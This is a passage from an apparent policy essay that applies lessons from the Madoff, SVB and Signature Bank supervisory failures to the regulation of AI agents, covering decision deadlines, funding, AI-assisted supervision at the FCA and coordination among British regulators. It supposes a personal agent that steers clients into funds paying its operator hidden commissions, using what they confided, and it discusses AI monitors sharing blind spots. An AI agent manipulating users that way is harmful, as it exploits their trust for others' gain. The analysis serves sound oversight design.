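| Too few skilled staff | Staffing fell behind the growth of banks | Examiners lacked expertise in fraud and trading | Worse, because the same staff have more to read |
| Too many alerts | 31 open findings, most of them not about the main danger | Little sign of this; the SEC mishandled a few good tips | Worse, unless the regulator sorts them well |
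| Unclear authority | Several bodies had a say in one agreement | Two offices worked on one firm; one team feared liability | None |
| Culture of consensus | Staff waited for more evidence | Little sign of this | Possibly worse, because there is always more data to wait for |
| Dependence on the company's explanation | Supervisors did find flaws in the bank's own tests | Staff accepted implausible answers | Better, if the records come from someone else |
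| Political or industry pressure | Staff felt pressure to reduce burdens | Kotz found no improper influence | Little |

Access would help most by making regulators less dependent on the company for information, but only if it includes records kept independently of the company, such as a broker's list of orders. Madoff fabricated his trading records, so a live connection to his computers would have given the SEC the same false information sooner.

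This dependence could be an even bigger problem with AI. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation relies on a company being able to explain its own failures, but reliable information about why an AI agent made a decision may not exist. Unlike Madoff, who knew the truth and hid it, an operator might sincerely give a regulator a wrong explanation.

More access also lengthens the queue of cases to investigate. In the earlier example, if staff could investigate only 300 of the nearly 500 false alarms a year, the backlog would grow by nearly 200 a year. After two years, a report of a real breach would wait about 16 months if staff took cases in order.

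Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people overseeing an AI system can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. If they have the responsibility without the power, oversight creates an illusion of control. Gaube and colleagues mostly have hospitals and companies in mind, but their argument also applies to a regulator that can read an operator's data and can't order the operator to stop.

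### Thresholds that force a decision

The Federal Reserve's procedures listed ten factors for examiners to consider before taking enforcement action, such as the number and severity of open findings. But the procedures did not specify how many findings would warrant action. GAO recommended measurable criteria, and the Federal Reserve agreed to clarify its procedures. Officials had earlier argued that fixed criteria might leave examiners little room to respond to new risks. That concern is fair, but a rule can set a deadline for a decision and still leave the choice of remedy open.

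The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises some banks, adopted a rule of this kind in August 2023. If a bank has not fixed a serious problem by the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider enforcement action, and must explain in writing if they think none is warranted. The FDIC had supervised Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The agency had warned Signature about liquidity in 2018 but took enforcement action only the day before the bank failed. If the rule had been in force, examiners would have had to consider action as early as 2019.

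Thresholds also have to be based on the right measure. American law already required regulators to act as a bank's capital fell, but Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a capital ratio of 12% at the end of 2022, which was above average for its size. Capital is a late sign of trouble, so the rule never forced regulators to act. Users' proven losses would be a similarly late sign for an AI assistant, which is another reason to base triggers on the operator's conduct. FDIC officials warned that the indicators relevant to one crisis may not matter in the next, so the regulator would have to revise its list regularly.

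An examination cycle is too long for a system that makes 10,000 bookings a day. A better rule for AI would give a named official seven days after a credible alarm to either order at least the mildest useful step or record why not. The official should be able to act alone in ordering small, reversible steps, as the president of Italy's data protection authority can in urgent cases. Kotz was considering a related recommendation, that the SEC record who decided whether to act on each tip.

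Staff could avoid such a deadline by never classifying an alarm as credible, much as the Federal Reserve's examiners noted interest-rate problems for years without issuing a finding. The deadline should therefore run from when the alarm or complaint arrives.

### Money, publicity and outside pressure

Independent funding protects a regulator from a legislature that wants to cut its budget, but does not guarantee enough staff. The Federal Reserve funds supervision from its own income, but its supervisory headcount fell anyway. A levy that rises with the number of people using AI assistants would at least make the budget grow with the workload. The regulator would also need to spend the money on the right skills. After the Madoff fraud, outside experts recommended that half of the SEC's examination staff earn an industry certification within three years.

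Regulators should also publish their response times, including the slowest cases and the number still open, because internal assessments can be too generous. The Federal Reserve Board rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, a few months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Publishing response times would tempt regulators to close cases early. Even without that pressure, the SEC closed its Madoff examinations with many questions unresolved, so an outside auditor should reopen a random sample of closed cases.

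A private right of action would let users sue an operator without waiting for the regulator. Because users rarely notice steering and each loses little, this right would work better if they could sue as a group and use the regulator's findings as evidence. If the regulator missed its deadline, users could also have a right to ask a court to make it decide, though the court could not dictate the decision.

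Whistleblowers can tell a regulator where to look, which saves more time than another data feed. But the SEC had detailed complaints about Madoff and turned down a complainant's offers of further evidence. Regulators therefore need deadlines for handling the reports they receive. The experts who reviewed the Madoff examinations proposed that the SEC vet each tip within 30 days and begin any examination within 60. The examinations office accepted this and the other 36 recommendations.

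### Supervision by AI

AI could relieve the shortage of staff. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommends that the FCA build an "Agentic Supervisory Model". AI tools would support human supervisors and look for patterns across firms that no single firm could see. In time, the FCA's agents might exchange information directly with firms' agents, under rules about identity, permissions, audit and escalation. Mills suggests phasing this in, with simpler arrangements for small firms. The FCA's board and executive still have to decide which of the review's seven recommendations to adopt.

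Mills recognises that success depends less on the technology than on how supervisors sort and act on what it finds. The review also asks the FCA to set its thresholds so that closer monitoring does not discourage innovation. This is reasonable, but concern about burdening firms slowed the Federal Reserve's staff. The FCA should set the thresholds in writing before any particular firm has a stake in them.

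The larger risk is that the regulator's AI has the same faults as the systems it monitors. Mills warns that firms relying on similar models could fail in the same way at once, and the FCA could fail with them if it uses the same model. Suppose an operator's monitor and the FCA's tool each miss 10% of breaches. Both would miss only ten of 1,000 breaches if their mistakes are independent, but as many as 100 if they run on the same model and have the same blind spots.

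The FCA could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and relying on simple counts where those are enough. It should also test its own tools with planted breaches, just as examiners can test a company's monitor. If an FCA agent accepted claims from a firm's agent without checking them, it would repeat the SEC's mistake with Madoff.

Even with better tools, the FCA could not act against companies outside its remit. Mills reports that about 26% of people trust general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but personalised support from these assistants can fall outside the FCA's rules. The FCA might see that an assistant was steering people towards bad investments but have no authority to stop it. Mills therefore also recommends securing and adapting the boundary of what the FCA regulates.

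### Several regulators, one case

Even where the law is clear, it may divide one breach among several authorities. Suppose a personal agent uses what a client has told it in confidence about their money worries to sell them a fund that pays the agent's operator a hidden commission. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could treat the hidden commission as misleading, the data protection regulator (ICO) could investigate the use of what the client confided, and the FCA could examine any regulated investment advice. Each authority might consider its part too minor to pursue.

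These three and the communications regulator, Ofcom, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement on personal AI agents, covering their current work, their plans for collaboration and how existing law applies to these agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). On 16 November they wrote to ministers about their coordinated work and what they expect of firms (DRCF, 2026). In the letter, they complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

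Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain eight days later. The same day, the CMA (2026) responded that consumer law applies to Muse, and noted that such agents also raise questions of data protection and financial services. Of these three areas of law, the CMA enforces only consumer law.

The British regulators are talking to each other before a scandal, unlike the two SEC offices that failed to do so while examining Madoff. But a joint statement doesn't settle who acts first in a particular case. If three regulators each spent a week deciding that the booking agent was mainly another's responsibility, the agent would make another 210,000 bookings. They could avoid this with a shared register of open cases and a rule that whichever regulator hears of a breach first leads the case until another formally accepts it. The deadline for a decision should run from the first report to any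 of them, so that passing the case on does not extend it.
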